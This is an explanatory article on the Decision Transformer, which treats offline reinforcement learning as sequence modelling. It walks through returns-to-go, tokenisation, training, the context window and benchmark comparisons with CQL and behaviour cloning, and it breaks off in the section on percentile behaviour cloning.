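# Decision Transformer: reinforcement learning as sequence modelling, and the role of the context window

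## What problem does a Decision Transformer solve, and what must one know first?

A Decision Transformer is a neural network that chooses actions by predicting the next item in a sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. Chen, Lu and colleagues proposed it in *Decision Transformer* (2021) as a replacement for the usual algorithms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The network learns from recordings of past behaviour, and a user steers it by stating how much reward it should collect. Researchers have since asked how much it gains from seeing more of its recent past, and whether it can do better than the behaviour in those recordings.

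Suppose a laboratory has a year of logs from a two-legged robot. In some runs the robot crossed the room, and in many it fell after a few steps. Several controllers drove it, some of them half-finished, and nobody recorded which one was running when. The laboratory wants a controller that walks at least as well as the best runs, but falls are now too expensive to risk another, so it has only the logs to learn from.

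### States, actions and returns

Each entry in the log covers one timestep. The state is the robot's situation at that moment, here the angles and speeds of its joints. The action is what the controller did, here the force it applied at each joint. The reward is the step's numerical score, such as the distance gained minus a penalty for energy use. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each possible action.

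One run from start to finish is an episode, and its record (states, actions and rewards in order) is a trajectory. The return is the sum of the rewards in the episode. The return-to-go at timestep t is the sum from that timestep to the last one, T:

R̂(t) = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)

A run with rewards 1, 2, 0 and 3 has a return of 6, and its returns-to-go are 6, 5, 3 and 3. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms multiply a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. Chen and colleagues add up the rewards without discounting them.

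The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities have the Markov property, which means that given the present state and action, the past adds no information about what comes next. As a result, some policy that uses only the present state earns as much reward, on average, as any policy that uses the whole history of the episode.

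For the robot, this holds roughly if the state includes speeds as well as positions. It fails with a single camera image, because a still picture of a leg doesn't show which way the leg is swinging, a problem called partial observability. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, model it by adding a set of observations and a probability for each observation given the hidden state, and they let the policy depend on the history of observations. In video games, the common fix is to stack several consecutive frames into one state, which shows how a ball is moving.

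The Markov property concerns the best action. History can still help predict which action a log records next, even when the state is complete, because the policy that produced the log may have used memory. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) includes maze recordings of this kind. The controller that produced them steers towards a series of waypoints and tracks which ones it has reached, so it can take different actions at the same position in the maze.

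### Learning without further trials

Levine and colleagues define offline reinforcement learning as the search for the best policy from a fixed dataset, without acting in the environment to collect more data. The policy or mixture of policies that produced the data is called the behaviour policy. Offline learning suits medicine, for example, because hospitals hold long records of treatments and outcomes, and no clinician would let a half-trained program experiment on patients. If no trajectory in the dataset reaches a region of high reward, an algorithm may have no way to discover it. Levine and colleagues set that case aside and identify the practical difficulty as judging what would have happened if the agent had taken actions other than those recorded.

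Behaviour cloning avoids that judgement. It ignores the rewards and trains a network to output the recorded action for each recorded state, much as an image classifier is trained to output labels. Trained on the robot's log, the network would learn to imitate the falls as well as the walks. According to *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such imitation often cannot surpass the behaviour policy, which is a serious defect when that policy was poor. Filtered behaviour cloning instead imitates only the trajectories with the highest returns, but this discards much of the log.

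Cloning also suffers from compounding errors. A single mistake can put the robot in a posture that isn't in the log. The low error rate no longer applies there, and the robot may go on making mistakes until the episode ends. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a worst-case theorem. If the cloned policy errs with probability ε per timestep on states like those in the data, and an episode lasts H timesteps, the best possible guarantee on the expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε, even if every recorded action is optimal. If the learner could also obtain correct actions for the states it reaches, the guarantee would grow only as Hε. With 1,000 timesteps and one error in 10,000, H²ε is 100 mistakes and Hε is 0.1, leaving aside a constant.

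Value-based methods do use the rewards. They learn a function Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on, and they pick the action with the highest Q. They usually learn it by bootstrapping, which means correcting one estimate with the help of another:

target = r + γ × (highest Q in the next state)

new Q = old Q + learning rate × (target − old Q)

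Suppose the estimated value of a short step in the current state is 4. In the log, this step earned a reward of 1 and led to a new state, where the best action has an estimated value of 10. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The temporal-difference error is the target minus the old estimate, which is 6. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate rises by half of that, to 7. Many such updates pass information about late rewards back to early decisions, one timestep at a time.

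Offline, using the highest estimate causes trouble. Suppose the log never shows a leap from the new state. The network must still output some number for a leap, say 30. The target becomes 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28, and the estimate for the short step jumps from 4 to 16. A robot that could still practise would try the leap, fall over, and lower the estimate, but with a fixed log nothing lowers it, and later updates spread the error to earlier states. These errors do not average out, because the maximum favours estimates that are too high. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this an "overestimation cascade".

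Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment that shows the effect. Soft actor-critic, a standard value-based method, was trained on a fixed dataset to control a simulated runner. Its return improved at first, then fell sharply as training continued. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, which is evidence against ordinary overfitting as the cause.

How much damage overestimation does depends on the data. Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained value-based methods on large, varied logs containing the complete learning histories of game-playing agents, without correcting for unseen actions. The logs came from deep Q-networks (DQN), an early value-based design. Trained offline, DQN beat the fully trained original in only 17 of 60 games, but a later variant, QR-DQN, beat it in 45. The risk therefore grows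 as the log gets narrower, and in practice logs are usually small or one-sided.

Most offline methods therefore discourage actions that the data does not support, and *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this conservatism as the field's dominant design principle. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduces CQL, which adds a penalty to the usual training error. The penalty lowers the value estimates of actions the learned policy favours and raises those of actions in the log. If the penalty has enough weight, the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value.

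A Decision Transformer is trained with supervised learning, as in behaviour cloning, but its network also receives the return-to-go as input. It does not learn value estimates.

### How a transformer predicts the next item

The transformer is the type of network behind today's language models. Its input is a sequence of units called tokens, which are mostly pieces of words in a language model and are returns-to-go, states and actions in a Decision Transformer. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that mix information between them in a step called self-attention.

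From each token's vector the layer computes three more, which go by the names query, key and value. (This "value" has nothing to do with Q.) To update token i, the layer multiplies its query with the key of each token j that it may use, which gives a score q(i)·k(j) that is large when the two vectors point the same way. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

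w(i, j) = exp(q(i)·k(j)) / sum over all m ≤ i of exp(q(i)·k(m))

The output for token i is the weighted average of the value vectors, using these weights. If only two tokens are available and their scores are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Training adjusts the numbers that produce queries and keys, so the network learns which earlier tokens matter for a given prediction.

The restriction to tokens up to position i is called the causal mask. It prevents the network from copying the answer from later in the sequence during training, so each position in a recorded sequence can serve as a separate training example, in which the network predicts what comes next from the tokens so far. After training, appending a new item to the sequence and running the network again gives the next prediction.

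The context window is the set of recent tokens that the network receives. Older tokens have no direct effect on the output, since a plain transformer carries no other memory from one prediction to the next. A Decision Transformer with context length K receives the last K timesteps at three tokens each, so its window holds about 3K tokens. In a Markov decision process, the best policy needs only the current state, so any benefit from a larger K needs explaining.

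### The two benchmarks

Most of the evidence on Decision Transformers comes from two collections of recorded behaviour. The first is D4RL, from Fu and colleagues, which pairs each dataset with a simulator. Researchers train a policy on the data alone, then run it in the simulator to measure its return. The simulated bodies that recur are Hopper, which has one leg, and HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which have two. Fu and colleagues made the data by training policies with soft actor-critic and recording their behaviour at different stages of training.

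| Dataset | Origin of the trajectories | Timesteps |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | One partly trained policy, at about a third of an expert's score | 1 million |
| Medium-replay | Everything the learning agent experienced on its way to the medium level | 200,920 (Hopper), 101,000 (HalfCheetah), 100,930 (Walker2d) |
| Medium-expert | Medium and expert trajectories in equal parts | 2 million |

Medium-replay most resembles the robot's log, with clumsy early attempts next to better late ones. Chen and colleagues give its size as about 25,000 to 400,000 timesteps for the environments they used, so two papers that name the same dataset may not have used the same file.

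Raw returns differ widely between the bodies. The expert earns about 3,234 in Hopper and 12,135 in HalfCheetah. Fu and colleagues therefore rescale them:

normalised score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

Random play scores 0 and the expert scores 100, so a Hopper return of 923.5 becomes 29.0. Scores above 100 are possible because the expert is one particular trained agent, which others can outperform. Overestimation can make an agent worse than random play. On the medium HalfCheetah data, soft actor-critic with no correction for overestimation scored −4.3, while behaviour cloning scored 36.1.

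Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) report in *Minari* that D4RL is still the default benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, although it depends on unmaintained software. They rebuilt its navigation and manipulation tasks on current software and published a separate set of walking data with stronger experts. A score of 100 in that set equals 1.34 times the D4RL expert's return in HalfCheetah and 1.49 times in Walker2d, so its scores are not comparable with D4RL scores.

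The second benchmark uses Atari video games, where the state is a stack of screen images and the actions are joystick moves. Agarwal and colleagues trained five DQN agents on each of 60 games and stored all their experience, about 50 million transitions per agent. Each transition consists of an observation, the action, the reward and the next observation. To make the games less predictable, the emulator repeated the previous action instead of the agent's chosen one with a probability of 25%. Chen and colleagues used 1% of this data, 500,000 transitions per game, for Breakout, Qbert, Pong and Seaquest. This small sample loses much of the size and variety that had helped uncorrected value-based methods.

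Atari scores use the same formula, with a professional gamer in place of the expert. The gamer's lead over random play varies widely between games. In Breakout, random play earns 2 points and the gamer earns 30, so a raw score of 76.9 gives a normalised score of 267.5. In Seaquest, the gamer earns 42,055, so a normalised score of 267.5 would require more than 112,000 points. A mean over the four games can therefore depend mostly on Breakout.

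## How does a Decision Transformer turn recorded behaviour into decisions?

A Decision Transformer takes a return as input and outputs an action, which reverses the value-based approach of estimating the return from an action. Others had tried this reversal before Chen and colleagues, and much of the design comes from those earlier versions.

### Upside-down reinforcement learning

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed training a network to follow commands such as "get so much reward within so much time". For any two moments in a recorded episode, the method adds up the rewards between them and, in hindsight, treats the action at the earlier moment as a correct example of how to earn that total in that time. An episode of 1,000 timesteps contains about half a million such pairs, and a poor episode yields as many as a good one of the same length.

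This avoids an old problem with treating reinforcement learning as supervised learning. Supervised learning needs the right answer for each input, but a reward only measures how good the agent's action was, not which action would have been better. In *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) quote what Barto and Dietterich wrote in 2004 about turning reinforcement learning entirely into supervised learning: "In general, there is no way to do this." A recorded action may well be a poor way to earn the most reward, but it is still a right answer for how to earn the reward that its episode earned.

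Srivastava and colleagues built a working version. Its core is a behaviour function, which gives the probability of each action a in state s when the agent should earn a return d within h steps:

B(a, s, d, h) = P(action = a | state = s, return over the next h steps = d)

In a very small environment, counting is enough to compute B, which is the share of recorded segments with the right s, d and h that begin with action a. In the paper's toy example, one action in the starting state gives a reward of 2 and leads to a second state, where the only available action gives a reward of −1. Another action in the starting state gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. An agent that should earn a total of 1 must therefore start with the action that gives 1 if it should do so in one step, and with the action that gives 2 if it should do so in two steps.

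Most commands match no recorded segment exactly, so a neural network replaces the table and generalises between similar cases. However, the network could ignore the command, because it can lower its training error a good deal by relying on the state alone. When Srivastava and colleagues simply joined command and state into one input, the results varied widely from run to run. Layers that multiply the two together worked more reliably. After training, the researchers gave one agent in a lunar-landing game a range of commands, and the returns it earned had a correlation of about 0.98 with those requested.

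Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, developed nearly the same method at the same time. Their return-based version draws a target return at the start of an episode and keeps it fixed to the end. Srivastava and colleagues object that this creates a mismatch between training and acting. Suppose every timestep earns 1 and an episode lasts 100 timesteps. In the training data, the state at timestep 90 always comes with a return-to-go of 11, so an agent that still receives a target of 100 at that point has an input it never saw in training. Srivastava and colleagues' agent subtracts each reward from the desired return after each timestep, and the Decision Transformer does the same.

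In both projects the agents mostly practised in the environment and added their new episodes to the training data. According to *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), return-conditioned supervised learning in general began this way and later moved to fixed datasets. Chen and colleagues used fixed datasets from the start. They also used a transformer and gave it a stretch of recent history, whereas the earlier experiments had used the current state (or, in one video game, a stack of eight frames). Schmidhuber had already suggested using history for tasks in which the current input does not reveal the full state, by means of a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next.

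### From a trajectory to tokens

Chen and colleagues replace each reward in a trajectory with the return-to-go, since the choice of an action should depend on the reward still to be earned. They then write out each timestep in the order return-to-go, state, action:

R̂(1), s(1), a(1), R̂(2), s(2), a(2), …, R̂(T), s(T), a(T)

With this order, the network can predict a(t) at the position of s(t), where the causal mask gives it access to the current return-to-go and state but not to a(t). The rewards remain recoverable because R̂(t) − R̂(t+1) = r(t). A window of two or more timesteps therefore contains the latest reward as the difference between successive returns-to-go.

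Take an episode with rewards 1, 0, 2 and 3. Its returns-to-go are 6, 5, 5 and 3. With a context length of K = 2, the episode provides three full windows, each with two predictions to learn:

| Window | First prediction | Second prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 6, s1, a1, 5, s2, a2 | a1 from 6, s1 | a2 from 6, s1, a1, 5, s2 |
| 5, s2, a2, 5, s3, a3 | a2 from 5, s2 | a3 from 5, s2, a2, 5, s3 |
| 5, s3, a3, 3, s4, a4 | a3 from 5, s3 | a4 from 5, s3, a3, 3, s4 |

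The actions a2 and a3 each occur twice, once with a preceding timestep and once without. Similarly, a window of 20 timesteps trains the network on histories of every length from 1 to 20. The network needs this training at the start of an episode, when little history is available. Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022) also point out that a trained model can run with a shorter context than it had in training. Their paper, *Online Decision Transformer*, presents a version that continues to learn by practising in the environment.

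The tokens still have to become vectors of equal length. A return-to-go is one number, while a state in HalfCheetah has 17 numbers and an action has 6. Each kind of token has its own embedding, a linear layer that multiplies the numbers by a learned matrix and adds a learned constant to produce a vector of 128 numbers. Atari screens first pass through a small image-processing network like the one DQN used. Returns in the thousands would be far larger than the other inputs, so implementations scale them down. DI-engine, an open-source library of reinforcement learning algorithms, divides them by 1,000 by default, so a return-to-go of 3,600 becomes 3.6.

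Self-attention alone does not account for when a token occurred, so Chen and colleagues add a learned vector for each timestep of the episode to all three of that timestep's tokens. GPT-type language models usually number positions within the window instead. In a Decision Transformer, a token from timestep 700 carries the vector for 700 wherever it stands in the window, so the network can learn behaviour that depends on how far the episode has run. These vectors partly make up for the missing time horizon in the command. Schmidhuber had said one could omit the horizon when only an episode's total reward matters. The drawback is that the model needs a vector for every timestep it may reach. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists a default maximum of 4,096 for its implementation.

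### Training

Each training update uses a batch of windows. To draw each window, the program picks a trajectory with probability proportional to its length, then picks a random stretch of K timesteps from it. If the robot's log contains one walk of 1,000 timesteps and one that ends in a fall after 100, the program picks the longer walk ten times as often. Zheng and colleagues observe that where every timestep earns some reward, long trajectories tend to have high returns, so this sampling favours good behaviour. But ordinary behaviour cloning has the same bias if it samples individual timesteps evenly, so the sampling cannot explain a difference between the two methods.

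For continuous actions such as joint forces, the loss is the mean squared error over the window:

L = (1/K) × sum over k = 1, …, K of ‖a(k) − â(k)‖²

Here k counts timesteps from the start of the window, a(k) is the recorded action, and â(k) is the network's prediction from R̂(1), s(1), a(1), …, R̂(k), s(k). For discrete actions such as joystick moves, the network outputs a probability for each possible move, and the loss is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p(a(k)). This term is 0.22 if the network gave the recorded move a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 if it gave it 0.1.

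The network takes states and returns-to-go as inputs, but the loss does not train it to predict them. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Chen and colleagues argued that good performance does not require such predictions.

A network trained with squared error can average two good actions into a bad one. Schmidhuber gives the example of an agent with an obstacle in its path, where the action 0.0 means steering left, 1.0 means steering right and 0.5 means going straight on. In the recorded episodes, steering left and steering right led to a return of 10 equally often. When the agent receives the command to earn 10, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, 0.5, which takes it into the obstacle. Cross-entropy over discrete moves avoids the problem because the network can give left and right a probability of one half each. A Decision Transformer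 for continuous control outputs a single action, so it risks the same mistake when its context window does not show which of two good options the behaviour policy was pursuing. Zheng and colleagues let their model output a normal distribution instead, which helps it explore, but a normal distribution fitted to the two options would still have its peak at 0.5.

### Acting

To use the trained model, the user sets a target return and runs this loop:

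```
returns = [target]; states = [first state]; actions = []
until the episode ends:
    action = model(last K timesteps of returns, states, actions)
    reward, next_state = environment(action)
    append action to actions
    append next_state to states
    append (latest return - reward) to returns
```

The model also receives the timestep numbers, which the pseudocode leaves out. Anything older than K timesteps is dropped from the input. Early in an episode, before the window is full, some programs pad it with empty entries. In a forum thread, *Padding in Decision Transformers Inference*, a user of one such program asks why it pads every shorter window to 20 timesteps when transformers can handle sequences of varying lengths.

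Now suppose the user asks for a return of 8 with K = 2, and the rewards are again 1, 0, 2 and 3.

| Timestep | Input to the model | Reward received |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, s1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8, s1, a1, 7, s2 | 0 |
| 3 | 7, s2, a2, 7, s3 | 2 |
| 4 | 7, s3, a3, 5, s4 | 3 |

The episode ends with a return of 6, 2 short of the requested 8. During the episode, the only sign of this shortfall in the model's input is a return-to-go that is too high for the state. At timestep 4 the model receives a return-to-go of 5, whereas the recorded episode had 3 at that point. If no recorded trajectory earned 5 from a state like s4, the combination is new to the network, and its output depends on how it generalises.

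A target that is too low also causes problems. With a target of 2, the same rewards would produce the inputs 2, 1, 1 and −1, but no recorded timestep has a return-to-go of −1 in an environment without negative rewards. Where there are penalties, they raise the desired return, so a penalty of 100 for a crash adds 100 to it. Srivastava and colleagues found that this could make the desired return impossible to achieve in the lunar-landing game. They therefore capped it during evaluation at an estimate of the highest achievable return, whereas the Decision Transformer's loop has no cap.

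In training, the program computes the return-to-go from the rest of the recorded trajectory, so it is a fact, but during a rollout it is a request. Whether the model's actions can meet that request depends on the data and on how much chance there is in the environment. A Decision Transformer leaves earlier requests in the window unchanged, including those it has failed to meet. Schmidhuber's recurrent version instead rewrites them before each new action to match the rewards that actually followed, so that the agent's history always looks like complete success.

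### Typical settings

Chen and colleagues used small models with short windows. Reacher, listed in the table, is a simulated arm that must move its tip to a given point. Attention heads are parallel copies of the attention step, each with its own queries and keys.

| Setting | D4RL walkers | Reacher | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context length K | 20 | 5 | 30 (Pong: 50) |
| Tokens in the window | about 60 | about 15 | about 90 (Pong: 150) |
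| Layers | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Attention heads | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Vector width | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Windows per batch | 64 | 64 | 128 (Pong: 512) |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 |
| Length of training | 100,000 updates | 100,000 updates | at most 5 passes through the data |

A standard transformer layer of width d has about 12d² weights. Three layers of width 128 have about 590,000 weights and six have about 1.2 million, not counting the embeddings. Both are tiny compared with a language model. With the Hugging Face default of 4,096 timesteps, the table of timestep vectors would have 524,288 weights, almost as many as the three layers.

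A full Hopper episode lasts 1,000 timesteps, so a window of 20 covers 2% of it. Chen and colleagues got similar results with context lengths of 5, 20 and 100 on the D4RL tasks, but in Atari a single timestep of context did clearly worse than longer windows. They chose a shorter window for Reacher because its episodes are short and the state already includes the goal.

Published settings sometimes differ between implementations, so they are worth checking when comparing scores. For example, the learning rate rises from zero during warm-up, the initial phase of training. The original paper lists a warm-up of 100,000 updates for the D4RL models, which is their entire training, while DI-engine uses 10,000.

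The target return is also a setting, and the table below gives the values that Chen and colleagues used.

| Task | Target return | How it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,600 | Slightly above the D4RL expert's 3,234 |
| Walker2d | 5,000 | Chosen to match expert performance |
| HalfCheetah | 6,000 | About half of the D4RL expert's 12,135 |
| Reacher | 50 | Chosen to match expert performance |
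| Breakout | 90 | About the highest return in the dataset |
| Pong | 20 | About the highest return in the dataset |
| Qbert | 2,500 | About 5 times the highest return in the dataset |
| Seaquest | 1,450 | About 5 times the highest return in the dataset |

The Decision Transformer paper uses a lower target for HalfCheetah because the trajectories in its datasets fall further short of the expert than those for the other bodies. For the Atari games, it searches over targets of one, three and five times the highest return in the data. Such a search is awkward for offline learning because the obvious way to compare the targets is to play the game with each one, and for the robot that would mean more falls.

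### Trajectory Transformer: predicting the consequences too

Janner and colleagues (2021) introduced the Trajectory Transformer in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, which appeared in the same month as the Decision Transformer. The Trajectory Transformer also treats recorded behaviour as a sequence, but learns to predict every token, including states and rewards. It is therefore a model of the environment as well as a policy.

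The Decision Transformer uses three tokens for each timestep. The Trajectory Transformer uses more because it makes each number in a state or action a separate token, after rounding it to one of a fixed set of values. A timestep of HalfCheetah takes 25 tokens: 17 for the state, 6 for the action, one for the reward and one for the return-to-go.

The Trajectory Transformer chooses an action by planning ahead with beam search, a method that language models use to find likely sentences. The program extends the recent history with many possible continuations, keeps the most promising ones, and repeats the process from those. Janner and colleagues rank continuations by the rewards predicted along the way plus the predicted return-to-go at the end, rather than by probability as in a language model. The agent then carries out the first action of the best plan and plans again from the state it reaches.

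With the settings Janner and colleagues list, the Trajectory Transformer has four layers and four attention heads, receives 5 past timesteps, predicts 15 timesteps ahead and keeps 256 candidate plans. For HalfCheetah, at 25 tokens per timestep, it predicts up to 15 × 25 × 256 = 96,000 tokens per action, which makes action selection slow. A Decision Transformer needs one pass through its network per action. However, the Trajectory Transformer compares the predicted results of different actions before choosing one, and the user does not have to specify a target return. A Decision Transformer does not predict the results of its actions, so it cannot check whether the requested return is achievable.

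### What replaces policy improvement

The Decision Transformer lacks several standard parts of reinforcement learning. Its training targets are the recorded actions, which stay fixed during training, so it does not bootstrap. It also never takes a maximum over actions that the log does not contain.

The return-to-go is also undiscounted. A reward at the last timestep counts in full in the return-to-go of every earlier timestep, and it does not have to be passed backwards one update at a time. Srivastava and colleagues tested this property in upside-down reinforcement learning by withholding all rewards until the end of the episode. The conventional algorithms became unstable, learned very slowly or failed, and only one reached good returns on the landing task, with a few carefully chosen settings. Their own method kept much of its performance without modification. Without a discount, episodes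 must end, because the sum of rewards could otherwise grow without limit. Return conditioning can also use discounted returns, as Kumar and colleagues did in their labels.

The Decision Transformer also lacks CQL's penalty and any other form of deliberate pessimism. Chen and colleagues conjecture that it does not need one, because it does not optimise its actions against a learned value function whose errors it could exploit.

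But imitation by itself does not improve on the data. In most reinforcement learning, the algorithm repeatedly changes the policy towards actions with higher estimated returns. Here the user's choice of target has to do that work. Kumar and colleagues derive this division of labour from a standard problem, which is to find the behaviour with the highest expected return that stays close to the behaviour in the data. If τ is a trajectory, Z its return and μ the policy that collected the data, the solution has two parts:

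p(τ | Z) ∝ p_μ(τ | Z)

p(Z) ∝ p_μ(Z) × exp(Z/β)

Under the first line, trajectories with a given return should look just like the recorded trajectories with that return, which supervised learning can achieve. All of the improvement comes from the second line, which makes high returns more frequent than they were in the data. The constant β controls how much more frequent they become. If returns of 2 and 6 are equally common in the data and β is 2, the new distribution gives them probabilities of about 12% and 88%.

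A Decision Transformer goes further and puts all the weight on a single target. The simplest rule, from *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is to set that target to the maximum reward.

The same 2023 introduction adds that conditioning on reward has had most of its success with transformers and fixed datasets. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) treats the target as a separate function f(s, h), which gives the return to request in state s at timestep h. The learned policy does not depend on f, so a user can change the agent's behaviour by changing f, without retraining. In a Decision Transformer, the requested return also depends on the rewards the agent has already collected.

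The model can also help choose the target return. Chen and colleagues tested this on the toy problem of finding short paths through a network of 20 points, using 1,000 random walks of 10 steps each as training data. They trained the transformer to predict returns-to-go as well as actions. They then multiplied the predicted probability of each return by a weight that favoured short paths, and sampled the target from the resulting distribution. The weight for a path of length k was proportional to 11 − k, so a one-step path counted five times as much as a nine-step path. This method favoured short paths while keeping the targets realistic, and it didn't require knowing the length of the best path in advance. In their other experiments, Chen and colleagues omitted this step for simplicity and set the target by hand.

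## How does it compare with reinforcement learning and with plain imitation?

Chen and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer with value-based methods and behaviour cloning on both benchmarks. They trained it three times on each dataset, each time with a different random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. The spread between seeds shows how much a score depends on chance. The table gives the normalised Atari scores, with the spread after the ± sign.

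| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 ± 97.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 ± 61.7 |
| Qbert | 15.4 ± 11.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 ± 14.7 |
| Pong | 106.1 ± 8.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 ± 20.0 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 ± 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 ± 0.3 |

Chen and colleagues describe Decision Transformer as competitive with CQL in three of the four games, but the evidence is fairly thin. Decision Transformer leads by 56 points in Breakout, well within the spread of 97.5. CQL scored almost seven times as high in Qbert, and both methods stayed close to random play in Seaquest. CQL also has the higher mean over the four games, at 107.2 against 97.9.

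Value-based methods without CQL's penalty did far worse. QR-DQN had done well with the full logs, but with 1% of the data it scored at most 18 in any of these four games. The cloning baseline used the same transformer and settings as the Decision Transformer but left out the returns-to-go, so the difference between the two columns is the effect of conditioning on a return. Conditioning nearly doubled the mean score in Breakout and made no visible difference in Qbert.

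On D4RL, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 over the nine walking datasets, against 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for behaviour cloning. With the Reacher arm included, the averages were 69.2, 54.2 and 47.7. About three quarters of the lead over CQL on the walking datasets came from two of them, the medium-replay data for Hopper (82.7 against 48.6) and for Walker2d (66.6 against 26.7). However, Chen and colleagues took CQL's scores on the walking datasets from the original CQL paper rather than running it themselves.

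### CQL on the corrected datasets

Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, noted that those published scores were no longer comparable with the Decision Transformer's. The scores came from version 0 of the D4RL walking data, while the Decision Transformer's came from version 2, which had fixed some problems. The team therefore reran CQL on version 2, using code and settings from CQL's inventors. Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, later ran both CQL and the Decision Transformer with five seeds each.

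| Dataset | Decision Transformer, Chen and colleagues | CQL, as published | CQL, Emmons and colleagues | CQL, Bhargava and colleagues | Decision Transformer, Bhargava and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.6 | 44.4 | 49.1 | 47.0 | 42.6 |
| Hopper, medium | 67.6 | 58.0 | 64.6 | 70.5 | 73.0 |
| Walker2d, medium | 74.0 | 79.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 75.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 36.6 | 46.2 | 47.3 | 46.1 | 37.1 |
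| Hopper, medium-replay | 82.7 | 48.6 | 97.8 | 101.3 | 89.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 66.6 | 26.7 | 86.1 | 87.9 | 69.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 86.8 | 62.4 | 85.8 | 95.0 | 91.7 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 107.6 | 111.0 | 102.0 | 109.7 | 110.8 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 108.1 | 98.7 | 109.5 | 111.6 | 108.5 |
| Average | 74.7 | 63.9 | 80.6 | 83.6 | 77.5 |

Most of Decision Transformer's 2021 lead over CQL came from two CQL scores, one in Hopper that later doubled and one in Walker2d that later more than tripled. CQL was about six points ahead on average in both studies, and it won seven of the nine datasets in the later one. So the value-based method does better on these tasks when every timestep has its own reward.

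### When all the reward comes at the end

Chen and colleagues also tested a version in which they delayed the reward, so the agent earns nothing during the episode and receives the whole return at the last timestep. For example, an episode with rewards 1, 0, 2 and 3 becomes one with rewards 0, 0, 0 and 6, while its states and actions stay the same.

The returns-to-go of that episode change from 6, 5, 5 and 3 to 6, 6, 6 and 6. They no longer show how much of the return is still to come, but they still distinguish a good episode from a poor one at every timestep. During a rollout, the target now stays constant until the end, as it does in the training data. The Decision Transformer's supervised problem is therefore almost the same as before.

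CQL's problem becomes much harder because only the last transition contains a reward, and bootstrapping passes it back one timestep at a time. In an episode of 1,000 timesteps, the estimate for the first action depends on a chain of 999 later estimates, each with its own error. Discounting also shrinks the reward. With a common discount factor of 0.99, a reward at timestep 1,000 is multiplied by 0.99^999, or about 0.00004, when valued at timestep 1.

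Another difficulty is that the new reward depends on the whole episode. For the same final posture, the reward may be 1,000 after a slow run and 3,000 after a fast one, so no estimate based only on the present state and action can be right for both. Bhargava and colleagues think the longer chain of updates is the likely cause of CQL's losses, but they acknowledge that moving the reward may break the Markov property.

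In experiments by Bhargava and colleagues, CQL's average score over the nine datasets fell from 83.6 to 40.8, while the Decision Transformer's only went from 77.5 to 76.6. The 2021 test, which covered only Hopper, had shown an even steeper drop. CQL scored 9.0 on medium-expert data, 5.2 on medium and 2.0 on medium-replay, against 107.3, 60.7 and 78.5 for the Decision Transformer. Bhargava and colleagues did not find such a steep drop in Hopper, where their CQL scored 42.4, 73.9 and 83.1 on the same three datasets. The last two scores were slightly above the Decision Transformer's, although CQL's scores varied by 10 to 19 points across seeds. CQL lost more on the other simulated robots, for example falling from 87.9 to 29.0 on Walker2d medium-replay.

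In a maze task with a dense and a sparse reward, both compatible with the Markov property, switching from the dense to the sparse reward reduced CQL's score from 49.6 to 19.9 and the Decision Transformer's from 27.9 to 6.7. The Decision Transformer's robustness on the walkers may therefore be partly due to the artificial way that test moves the reward, and may not extend to every task with rare rewards.

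Chen and colleagues also tested late rewards in a small grid world called Key-to-Door. The agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and ends in a room with a door. It earns a reward for reaching the door only if it picked up the key. The training data was 10,000 episodes of random play, which succeeds 3.1% of the time. With the entire episode as its context, the Decision Transformer learned to succeed in 94.6% of attempts, compared with 13.3% for CQL and 1.6% for behaviour cloning. But cloning only the successful episodes, of which there must have been around 300, reached 95.1%.

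### Does the model only imitate the best episodes?

That last result suggests a simpler alternative. If a high target return merely makes the network imitate the best recorded episodes, behaviour cloning on only the best data should do just as well. Chen and colleagues tested this method, which they called percentile behaviour cloning, using the top 10%, 25% or 40% of all timesteps, ranked by the return of their episode.

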